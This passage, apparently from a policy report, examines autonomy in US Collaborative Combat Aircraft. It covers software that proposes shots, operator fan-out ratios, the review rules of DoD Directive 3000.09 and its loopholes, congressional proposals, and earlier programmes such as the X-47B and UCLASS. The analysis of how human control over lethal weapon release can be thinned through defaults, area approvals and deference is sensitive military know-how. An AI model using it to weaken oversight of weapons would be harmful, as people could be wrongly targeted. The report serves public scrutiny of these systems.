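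The Air Force has said less about the software used in the YFQ-42A's November missile shot. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that earlier flights with inert missiles tested the data link between the aircraft and the weapon, and whether the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. These tests provide little evidence of how well the software would judge a situation.

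Having the software propose shots could change the pilot's job more than any other step. In July, the operator told the aircraft to attack. In a battle, the software might compare several enemy aircraft, recommend a target and a shooter, and prompt the pilot to confirm. The pilot would still approve every shot but would do little of the comparing, and might have only a second or two to question the recommendation if also dodging missiles.

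The U.S. Air Force said in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. But in the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the tests showed that CCA can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

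The two statements are consistent if the pilot chooses one enemy aircraft and leaves the software to steer into position and time the launch. They would conflict if the pilot could set parameters such as "any hostile aircraft in this area for the next ten minutes", because the software would then choose the target. In the July test, the operator's order concerned one target, so the test does not show how broad the parameters could become.

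### Dogfighting software and machine learning

Research on this kind of software began before the Air Force had a CCA programme. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16s. Heron Systems' program won and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights.

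Heron used reinforcement learning. The program tries a move in a simulated fight, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring moves more likely. After a very large number of fights, it can find tactics that no programmer wrote. But the contest gave the programs their opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft must estimate from imperfect sensors.

DARPA and the Air Force next put learned software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard who could take over. The jet made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The flights included dogfights against an F-16 piloted by a human. The War Zone reported that in a later test, the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet playing the enemy, so the software no longer depended on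 perfect information.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's Skyborg project aimed instead to develop one core program that could fly different drones. The core flew on two types in 2021. In July 2023 the laboratory also had AI software fly an XQ-58 Valkyrie for three hours. According to Cantwell, Helfrich credits work going back to Skyborg with letting the first CCA progress so quickly. Skyborg's portable core also resembles the present arrangement under A-GRA more closely than the dogfighting programs do.

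It is much less clear how far the present CCA software relies on machine learning. Shield AI bought Heron in 2021 and calls Hivemind "AI-enabled" (Shield AI, 2026), but neither fact shows that a learned program chose the manoeuvres on a CCA. The companies' accounts of the February flights do not separate learned behaviour from rules that programmers wrote. Jensen's comparison with a student pilot concerns the order of the tests, not whether or how the software learns.

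Designers can combine fixed rules with machine learning. A fixed rule is enough to keep an aircraft out of a no-fly zone or at a set distance from its neighbour. Learning is more useful for problems such as when to turn away from an incoming missile, where there are too many possible situations to list. Suppose a learned program selects a turn that would bring two CCA within 400 feet of each other, but a fixed rule requires at least 1,000 feet. The rule can block the turn even if the turn would evade the missile.

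The mix of fixed rules and learned behaviours affects how much testing the software needs. Engineers can read a fixed rule and check what it will do, but they have to test a learned behaviour on many examples. If a manoeuvre succeeds in all of 1,000 independent simulated trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to situations like the ones in the simulation.

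Jensen wants pilots to be able to ask a large language model after a flight what the software did and why. This would help them more than pages of engineering data. But a language model can give a convincing explanation that is wrong, so the unit would need to check its answers against the aircraft's records.

### Replacing the software and keeping the aircraft

In June 2026 Anduril's Lattice became the third program in the competition to supply the mission software. The Air Force had named only Collins and Shield AI as suppliers in February, while Anduril was developing Lattice with its own money. The first round ends in mid-December 2026. Anduril builds one of the two aircraft and could end up supplying the software for both.

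The Air Force may change software supplier after the 2027 choice. It can buy licences over six years from a pool of six companies, and it plans a large fly-off after three years to decide whether to switch, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. The other three companies in the pool are General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

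Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* reports that the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a program is useful in combat and meets the needs of the people who fly with it. This gives companies a reason to listen to pilots, but it could encourage or discourage autonomy, because pilots might reward a program that reduces their workload or mark it down for doing something they did not expect.

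Helfrich plans to start with a basic working version and improve it continuously. Jensen wants pilots to fly, criticise the software, send in corrections and get a better version the next day. A one-day turnaround suits small faults in the display or in how an aircraft holds formation. For learned behaviour, a day allows many simulated trials but very few flights.

Replaceable software also lets the Air Force delegate more to its aircraft without buying anything new. Suppose it owns 150 CCA that wait for a pilot to name a target. If an update lets them recommend targets, all 150 gain that function at once, but the numbers on contract, delivered and fielded stay the same. A later update could remove the function just as quickly. Outside observers would need to know what each software version is allowed to do to follow these changes.

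Software that needs a better radar or more computing power still has to wait until the aircraft has that hardware. A new function may also need information that A-GRA does not yet carry, and the government would then have to extend the standard first.

### "Semi-autonomous", and the pressure to delegate more

The Air Force calls CCA "semi-autonomous", a term with two meanings. When Anduril used it for the YFQ-44A's first flight in October 2025, it meant that nobody was steering by hand. The aircraft was unarmed and had not yet flown with mission software. In the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the term means that a person selects the targets. A CCA could therefore choose its own route, formation and manoeuvres and still be a semi-autonomous weapon.

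Supporters expect software to take on more partly because air combat changes so quickly. In *Beyond the Airframe*, Bradley (2026), a retired F-16 pilot, writes that "the enemy gets a vote". Bradley wrote the piece for Shield AI, which has an obvious interest in the argument. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, went further after riding in the X-62A during a mock dogfight in May 2024, saying he would trust such software to decide whether to fire.

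An aircraft defending against radar and jamming may not have time to wait for a person. In July 2026 Hivemind flew on Green Wolf, an electronic warfare drone that is not a CCA. According to L3Harris (2026), which makes Green Wolf, the drones detected, analysed and responded to electronic threats on a live test range without human intervention. The Air Force eventually wants CCA to do electronic warfare, and A-GRA is meant to make it easier to add software that already works elsewhere.

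After Hivemind flew two BQM-177A target drones in December 2025, Veronica Wesson, who led the Navy's team, said the work was laying the foundation for "autonomous mission planning in the future", according to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aircraft development command. Mission planning would be a bigger step, but planning one flight is still a tactical task, and CCA have done nothing in tests that comes close to planning a campaign.

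Critics expect much the same growth in delegation but worry about its effect on human control. The War Room article predicts bundled approvals and deference, and a change that could lead to both has already appeared in CCA trials. Cantwell reports that pilots at first wanted as much information and detailed control as possible, but asked for less data as they gained confidence, especially in simulators.

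The Air Force welcomes this because a pilot with less to read can concentrate on the fight. Whether it weakens oversight depends on which data the pilots gave up. Pilots can manage without a drone's engine temperature, but they have little basis for refusing a shot if they no longer see why the software classified an aircraft as hostile.

Jamming may create the strongest pressure to loosen human control over weapon release. If only a person can release a weapon, a CCA that loses its radio link cannot begin a new attack, so an enemy with a good jammer could disarm it without firing at it. The Air Force could let pilots approve targets before the link fails, and broaden those approvals as the jamming got worse. This could be done with a software update and a change in procedure, which would be cheaper than fitting better radios. The Air Force could still say that a person had authorised every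 shot.

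## How many machines one person can supervise

A pilot can approve every shot for only a limited number of aircraft. The number of machines one person supervises is called the operator ratio. It can rise only if each machine operates longer without help or each request for help takes less of the operator's time.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study robots call the highest workable ratio "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it as

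*machines per operator = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1*

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with one machine, including working out which one needs help, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do and giving the order. The formula adds 1 for the machine the operator is dealing with at that moment.

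Suppose a CCA can fly acceptably on its own for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the pilot's attention. The formula gives 90 ÷ 30 + 1, or four aircraft. The pilot can attend to all four in two minutes, returning to each just as its 90 seconds run out. If combat cuts the neglect time to 30 seconds, the pilot can supervise only two. Supervising twelve at 30 seconds each would require aircraft that could act unattended for 330 seconds, a long time in an air battle.

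The pilot could also reach twelve by keeping the neglect time at 90 seconds and cutting each interaction to about eight seconds. Better displays might account for some of that reduction, but a pilot could also shorten interactions by confirming every proposal on the screen. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence that the software is good or that the pilot is in control.

The formula describes a best case. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) argue that it assumes the operator attends to robots in sequence and that it ignores false alarms. If missiles threaten all four aircraft at once, the pilot takes 90 seconds to get to the last one.

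Switching between machines also takes longer as their number grows. Olsen and Goodrich think that catching up on each robot's situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If every extra aircraft added a hypothetical three seconds to each interaction, the pilot in the example could handle three aircraft instead of four. With twelve, each would have to act unattended for 693 seconds, more than twice the original figure.

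Trust changes the neglect time. Operators who distrust a robot step in early and so can supervise fewer robots, while those who trust it too much can supervise more only by leaving each one alone for longer than they should.

With weapons, it is also hard to set a neglect time for an error that is rare, sudden and irreversible. The formula suits a robot whose performance declines gradually, such as one that drifts off course. A drone might search a road well for most of a ten-minute period and still attack a bus in the second minute.

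### One commander and about a hundred robots

The best field evidence that one person can supervise a very large number of machines comes from OFFSET, a programme DARPA started in 2017. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight*, the programme aimed to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's two "swarm commanders" during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person could supervise such a swarm.

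The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the robots on a three-dimensional map. The team prepared a plan before each mission, and the commander launched it in stages. The commander could then add orders, such as to survey a building, and usually let the software choose the vehicles. Adams told Oregon State University that nobody could drive so many vehicles individually, and compared the commander to a quarterback choosing a play.

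To measure workload, the researchers recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers took the figure for visual workload from an existing model of a person supervising a single drone.

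Only 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, showed overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It happened while the communications network was failing and the team was switching to about 30 simulated vehicles, so system faults seem to have mattered more than the number of vehicles. Pressure to keep many robots moving also contributed to overload. During a 35-minute demonstration for visitors with 91 real robots available, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5% for the rest of that shift.

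This is good evidence that one trained person can send a large group of robots around a town. It is much weaker evidence that one person can approve attacks by a hundred weapons:

- The commanders had helped to develop the system, and other people changed batteries, watched for safety and revived robots that had been "hit".
- The swarm on the demonstration day passed 100 vehicles only after the team added simulated ones.
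- Robots identified enemies and civilians by reading printed tags, which is far easier than telling real people apart.
- The researchers measured how hard the commanders were working, and did not score how many of their decisions were wrong.

One person may be able to supervise fewer drones when mistakes are dangerous. In one episode, the software sometimes assigned real drones to a task meant for simulated ones, which could have injured the safety crew, so the commander had to pick out the simulated drones individually and felt "red lined". One of the commanders said that, without automatic allocation, they could not "split attention to focus on any higher level tasks". A person who has to check each weapon's target may face a similar problem.

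Another OFFSET team, in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), set out to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour that there may be no single upper limit.

Their own experiments tested the effect of changing the number of drones. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and had to say which colour of drone had disappeared. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but people did worse after a jump of eight. After small reductions, they still reported a higher workload than the new number alone would explain. The participants were members of the public doing an artificial task, but the finding could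 matter for a pilot who suddenly has to take over a lost colleague's CCA.

### How many CCA a pilot can direct

In January 2025 Major General Kunkel said that tests and simulations supported pairing each fighter with more drones than the Air Force had expected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Earlier suggestions ranged from two to five. The new number is secret, but Lockheed Martin's chief executive said on the same day that an F-35 could already control up to eight.

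Kunkel also said that these ratios needed only "simple autonomy, simple algorithms" and a little AI. This fits the formula, because even a basic program that holds formation and avoids collisions saves a pilot many small interactions. The Air Force could therefore reach a higher ratio before it has software that can judge targets well, by giving simple software broad permissions. That might be riskier than giving more capable software narrow permissions.

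In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the Air Force has connected everything (quoted in Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Trevithick adds that the ratio the service now expects is unclear, but past proposals ranged from three to eight CCA per fighter. Cropsey wants the choice of what to shoot to become "largely intuitive". That would shorten the interaction time, but the pilot would also examine each decision less.

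Most of the evidence for larger ratios comes from simulators. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* describes pilots using tablets to direct several CCA in simulated missions. As of October 2026, the Air Force had announced real flights in which an F-22 pilot controlled only one CCA at a time. Kunkel and Lockheed gave no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether a pilot with eight drones makes more mistakes than a pilot with two.

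Pilots' sense of their own workload is a poor substitute for error rates. In *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters*, forty military aircrew flew a virtual mission twice, a day apart, and some also had 45 minutes of practice at checking targets. The practice reduced errors and response times, but perceived workload fell by a similar amount with or without it. A pilot who feels more comfortable with a larger group of CCA may therefore be no better at spotting a wrong target.

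### When the radio link fails

Olsen and Goodrich compare a slow radio link to neglect, because in both cases the robot has to act without new instructions. If jamming cuts off a CCA for five minutes, the CCA needs a neglect time of five minutes, even if its pilot is supervising no other aircraft.

OFFSET's robots regularly lost contact, and always did inside buildings. When the network was congested, position reports arrived at least 30 seconds late. The team kept giving orders even though the display no longer showed where the vehicles were.

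Designers have to decide in advance what a machine will do if it loses contact with its supervisor. Suppose a pilot sends a CCA to attack an air-defence radar and the link fails on the way. The aircraft could return to base or circle somewhere safe until contact resumes. These are the most cautious options, but also the most vulnerable to jamming.

The CCA could instead continue the approved attack. A person would still have chosen the target, but the pilot could no longer call off the attack if an ambulance stopped beside the target. The approval also becomes less precise if the target can move. A radar truck travelling at 30 miles an hour could be anywhere within five miles after ten minutes, an area of almost 80 square miles. The CCA would then have to find a truck that looked like the right one, which comes close to selecting a target itself. If the approval expired after one minute,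 the area would be less than one square mile.

Finally, the CCA could attack any other radar it found, which would make it an autonomous weapon. Heavy jamming could make this option tempting even to a commander with plenty of operators.

Kunkel thinks a drone is less likely to lose its link if a crewed aircraft is flying next to it. But a pilot cannot stay close to eight or twelve CCA that have spread out to search a wide area, so assigning more CCA to each pilot may also make lost links more common.

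### From approving shots to approving areas

Suppose each CCA in a battle proposes one shot every two minutes. A pilot supervising two CCAs has to approve or reject a shot every minute. With twelve, the pilot has to do so every ten seconds while also flying a fighter.

The pilot could save time by approving a task that covers several shots, such as shooting down four enemy aircraft already marked on the screen. A person would still have chosen every target. The pilot could save even more time by approving an area and letting the software select targets there, if the rules on the use of force allowed it.

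Even when a person approves a whole area, the software usually takes over only more tactical decisions, not higher-level ones. Those decisions all concern the same engagement, and people still decide why the aircraft are there and which campaign they serve. The line between tactical and higher-level decisions becomes harder to maintain if the area covers hundreds of miles and the approval lasts for days, because the software would then help decide where the fighting takes place.

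Larger numbers of machines could move decisions up the chain of command in another way. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* asks whether CCA should answer to a nearby pilot or to a headquarters that plans the whole air campaign. In its example, F-35s and CCA are hunting enemy fighters when headquarters learns of a threat to an important aircraft hundreds of miles away. A commander could send the CCA to protect it and leave the F-35s to continue at greater risk. This is an operational decision because the commander must weigh one mission against another.

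If a person at headquarters makes that decision, control has moved to a higher level but remains with people. However, headquarters staff would face the fan-out problem with far more aircraft than any pilot supervises. CSIS imagines ten fighters flying with 100 CCA. If software recommended which of them to divert, and officers accepted its advice because they had no time to check it, the software would in practice be making operational decisions. That would be upward creep, caused partly by the number of machines.

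### Adding operators

An air force can relieve much of this pressure by using more people. With 100 CCA in the air, it would need nine operators at a time if each supervised twelve aircraft, and 50 if each supervised two. Round-the-clock coverage in eight-hour shifts would then take 150 people instead of 27, before allowing for leave, illness and training.

The F-22 and F-35 have only one seat, so the extra operators would have to work on the ground or in larger aircraft. They would probably be farther from the CCA and depend on longer radio links, which an enemy could try to jam. Adding operators reduces the number of machines each person has to supervise, but it does not help an aircraft that none of them can reach by radio.

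Training CCA operators may cost less than training pilots. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* reports Anduril's claim that, in an exercise at a simulated remote base, it taught operators and maintainers to use its CCA within a week, and that one maintainer could then prepare the aircraft for its next flight. Learning to judge targets in combat would probably take much longer.

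Sharing the work can also create extra work. On the last day of OFFSET, the two commanders ran the swarm together and divided the town between them. The one whose workload the researchers measured never reached overload and said the arrangement helped. The other felt busier, partly from having to explain planned moves and work out which of them had caused events near the boundary.

Software already lets small units fly drones with fewer operators. DefenseScoop describes an Army troop with 11 drones, three of which one soldier could fly together. If each of the other eight needed its own operator, the troop would need nine soldiers instead of 11, and each would have few enough drones to watch closely.

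## Rules on who may authorise the use of force

Pentagon policy allows a commander to approve an area and let software choose the targets inside it. But three senior officials must approve most weapons that can do this, once before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets out the procedure. Kathleen Hicks signed the directive seven months before she launched Replicator.

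The 2023 text appears to have remained in force in December 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. Almost three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still treated the 2023 version as current, and there was no public sign of a replacement by early December. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules on military AI may be secret.

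### Which weapons need senior review

The review covers autonomous weapons, including any that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Four kinds are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
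- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again firing only at equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The jamming exemption could cover much of what the Air Force wants from CCA in electronic warfare. A drone that found and jammed enemy radars on its own would not need senior review, as long as it could not also fire a missile at them.

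The directive does not apply to unarmed machines, mines, cyber weapons or manually guided munitions. The simplest Drone Dominance drones are probably in the last group. Of Replicator's four confirmed drones, only the Altius might need review, since the Ghost-X and C-100 are unarmed and the Switchblade 600 is semi-autonomous.

A weapon needs both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures make it substantially different from the version officials approved.

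### Who signs and what the tests must show

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a system before formal development. The system needs a second round of approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

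Laboratory work and early field experiments need no review, and CCA was still at that stage in early 2023, according to Breaking Defense. "Fielding" in the directive means making a weapon available for operational use, even if it is officially a prototype. Tests and exercises such as Emerald Flag do not count as fielding.

The first review mainly covers design. Officials check that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Its developers also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

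The second review requires evidence from realistic tests that include an enemy who adapts. The tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators must be able to understand what the weapon is doing and switch its functions on and off. The service must also watch for changes in data or surroundings that could cause failures.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Under it, the services are to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". If officials accepted one wrongful attack in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that a weapon met the limit. Drone Dominance's update cycle is 45 days. If engineers retrained the software that often and old results no longer counted, testers would have to run about 67 trials a day.

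Wood and Hamilton see this as the main difficulty with machine learning. Testing a model can take longer than building the next version, and even a small change in the training data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. They would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to catch problems during development, without weakening the review. The directive requires new tests after software changes but leaves much of the detail to the Pentagon's operational test office. The latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

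The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. Hicks held that post for most of Replicator's two years. She ran Replicator's steering group with the vice chairman, Admiral Grady, who had to sign both reviews. The two people pushing hardest for quick delivery therefore had considerable power over the reviews, though there is no public evidence that either misused it or that any weapon has received a waiver.

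### Two weapons and the updates that would change their status

A loitering munition whose operator marks each target needs no senior review, though it still needs testing and a separate legal review.

An update might then add a search mode, in which the operator draws a box on a map and the munition attacks any tank of a certain model that it finds there. In this mode the software selects the target, so the weapon needs senior review before formal development of the mode and again before fielding, even if operators almost always use the old mode.

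Munitions that lock on to a target after launch are harder to classify. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the operator's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets. This is realistic for a parked truck, but much less so for a radar truck that has been driving for ten minutes since the operator last saw it.

A CCA that proposes a shot is also exempt if it always waits for the pilot to order an attack on particular aircraft.

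An update could change this by altering a single default, so that the CCA no longer waits for an order but fires unless the pilot objects within five seconds. The sensors, missile and recommendation would be the same, and the pilot could still stop the shot. But because the software would not need permission to fire, the CCA would become a supervised autonomous weapon, and using it to attack would require senior review. An update that let the pilot approve an area instead of particular aircraft would also require senior review.

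The Air Force could use the five-second default without senior review if the CCA fired only at missiles aimed at it or other uncrewed aircraft. It is less clear whether the exemption would let the CCA fire at the fighter that launched them. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, and the directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define that word.

Whether a weapon goes to the three officials for review depends on its initial classification, which the service developing it usually makes. The service must document why a weapon is exempt, but a working group of Pentagon specialists advises on the question only if the service asks. A weapon wrongly labelled semi-autonomous might therefore never reach the officials.

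Whether a weapon needs review also depends on how it is *intended* to work. Just Security points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The directive requires commanders to get approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would need review. Enforcing this would require knowing which settings a unit had switched on.

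### What the public knows about reviews

No public record shows any Replicator system or CCA going through senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that in 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. In September 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed Replicator's consistency with the directive as an issue for Congress.

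Most of the machines we know about did not need review, so the silence doesn't show that the Pentagon ignored its rules. It matters more for the Altius and for Replicator's secret boats and long-range weapons. The CCA contracts of June 2026 cover final development, so if the Air Force had planned an autonomous attack mode for the first version, the first review should already have taken place.

The Air Force's public statements imply that it has no such plan. In a February 2026 statement on weapons integration, and again after the July missile test, it said that a person decides whether to release a weapon. The Air Force could change this policy and seek approval for an autonomous mode without any change in the law.

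The directive does not require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official cited it as saying that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous systems, as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version had no such requirement either and did not ban autonomous weapons.

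### What Congress has required

Congress has so far relied mostly on reporting requirements. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project that tracks AI policy, would extend the 30-day notice requirement to waivers. Committee members may therefore know about approvals that have not been made public.

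The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act, finished on 10 June 2026, would go further by writing the review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by reissuing a directive. According to Liang, the draft would require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon to log failures and near misses. After a disputed strike, such records could show whether a person or the software chose the target.

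Two parts of the draft apply above the tactical level. One would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. The other would require human judgment when the military uses AI to plan attacks, NOTUS reports, but the draft does not specify how much judgment is enough. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. Neither version had become law by 5 December.

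Suppliers have less power than they once had to impose their own limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The June memorandum directed agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable an AI system the military depends on.

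### The American and Chinese statements of November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's abbreviation for AI. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. That wording doesn't mention military decisions.

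Even if both governments meant what Bessent said, the agreement might not restrict either programme. A pilot who approves each shot is involved in the decision, but a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon and gives it an area to search arguably is too. The public accounts don't make clear which kind of involvement the leaders meant, or how either country would check what the other's software was doing.

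### Adequate or too loose?

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 update as a Pentagon official, thinks it is broadly adequate. He told NOTUS that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology, and that he was not very worried about a revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to avoid a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle, but even a reliable weapon will hit the wrong place if people give it bad information. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. A review of the weapon's autonomy would probably not have prevented that. Horowitz would still like Congress to pass a law putting humans at the centre of decisions to use force.

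Human Rights Watch considers the directive too loose and objects that the 2023 version kept significant loopholes from 2012, including the waiver. Michael Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association in March 2023, thought the revision was meant to make autonomous weapons easier to field by clarifying how to get them approved. He may be right, though a clear procedure also makes it easier to tell when someone has skipped it. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for "robust guardrails" in the 2027 act.

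The directive can block an autonomous attack weapon that a service openly describes as one, because three named officials must sign off on it and any of them can refuse. But they all work under the same defence secretary, and they decide what "appropriate" human judgment means. As Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2023, the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A secretary who wanted far more autonomous weapons could have them under the present text if those officials agreed.

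The rules are weaker still above the level of a single engagement, because the directive covers only weapons. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other machines to strike them. This would bring much of the software that coordinates drones under review. But it would not cover a program that directed a headquarters to switch from attacking airfields to attacking ports and left officers to choose the targets.

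## Earlier US uncrewed combat aircraft that were cancelled or redirected

Before the Air Force ordered CCA into production, the Pentagon had spent more than 25 years trying to build an uncrewed aircraft that could fight with some autonomy. None of the public efforts described here put such an aircraft into a combat-ready squadron. The most expensive, a plan for stealthy carrier-based strike jets, became a tanker program.

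### From J-UCAS to the X-47B

In 1999 DARPA began one project for an uncrewed combat aircraft with the Air Force and another with the Navy. The Navy project had the fairly modest aim of flying into defended airspace and finding targets for crewed aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015). GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* records that the Pentagon merged the two projects into Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS) in October 2003. J-UCAS had the far more ambitious aim of producing a network of armed jets that could survive deep in enemy territory, attack air defences and jam radars.

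The early tests went well. In 2005 two of Boeing's X-45A test aircraft flew a simulated attack in which their software chose the one better placed to strike and a person on the ground authorised the strike. Funding was more of a problem. The Pentagon had cut more than $1 billion from J-UCAS in early 2004, according to *Innovation Lost*, a 2016 study by Turner and Wickert from the Pentagon's National Defense University. A defence review ended the programme in 2006 and required the Navy to develop a carrier aircraft with a longer range. The Air Force turned to a new long-range bomber.

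The Navy started with a demonstration project, giving Northrop Grumman a $635.8 million contract in August 2007 for two X-47Bs, tailless jets about the size of a fighter. It eventually spent more than $1.4 billion on the project. Navy budget papers describe an aircraft that would launch and land by itself and operate in the controlled airspace around a carrier.

In July 2013 an X-47B made the first autonomous landing on a carrier. Aerospace America's *Was it wise or foolish for U.S. Navy to choose a refueling* reports seven such landings that year, and in each the aircraft caught the third of four arresting wires, the one Navy pilots aim for. On another approach that July, the aircraft detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted to an airfield ashore. In April 2015 an X-47B became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel in flight, taking on about 4,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker.

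These achievements demonstrated flight autonomy in one of the hardest places for a pilot to land. The X-47B did not have to find a target, avoid a missile or release a weapon, so its success showed little about mission autonomy.

### How UCLASS lost its strike mission

In June 2011 the Pentagon approved a programme to turn this work into an operational aircraft, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike system (UCLASS). It was meant to survive in highly contested airspace, watch for long periods and hit targets precisely.

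The requirement began to shrink within 18 months. In December 2012 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who approve what the services may buy, shifted the emphasis to surveillance in undefended airspace. Turner and Wickert report that the Navy had asked to cut the weapons load from about 6,000 pounds to 1,000. The council made affordability the top priority. The aircraft needed for one continuous surveillance patrol 600 nautical miles from the carrier could cost no more than $150 million in total. If that took two aircraft, each could cost $75 million, less than a crewed stealth fighter.

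The Navy also wanted UCLASS to fly for at least 14 hours without refuelling. A carrier typically launches and recovers aircraft for about 12 hours a day, so an aircraft with that endurance could stay up while the deck was closed. But Robert Martinage, a former Navy under secretary, argued that the 14-hour rule forced designers to give up stealth, weapons and room for later additions. If he was right, the Navy could not simply follow its stated plan to upgrade a surveillance drone into a strike aircraft later.

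Congress objected. Senator John McCain called the Navy's approach "strategically misguided", and the defence authorisation law for 2016 required the Navy to develop an aircraft that could penetrate defended airspace. The dispute delayed the main development contract by about three years. In February 2016 the Pentagon dropped both versions and asked for an uncrewed tanker instead, which became the MQ-25 Stingray. GAO's *Navy Unmanned Aerial Refueling System* (2017) lists just two key requirements for the tanker, operating from a carrier and refuelling other aircraft.

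### Why the Navy ended up with a tanker

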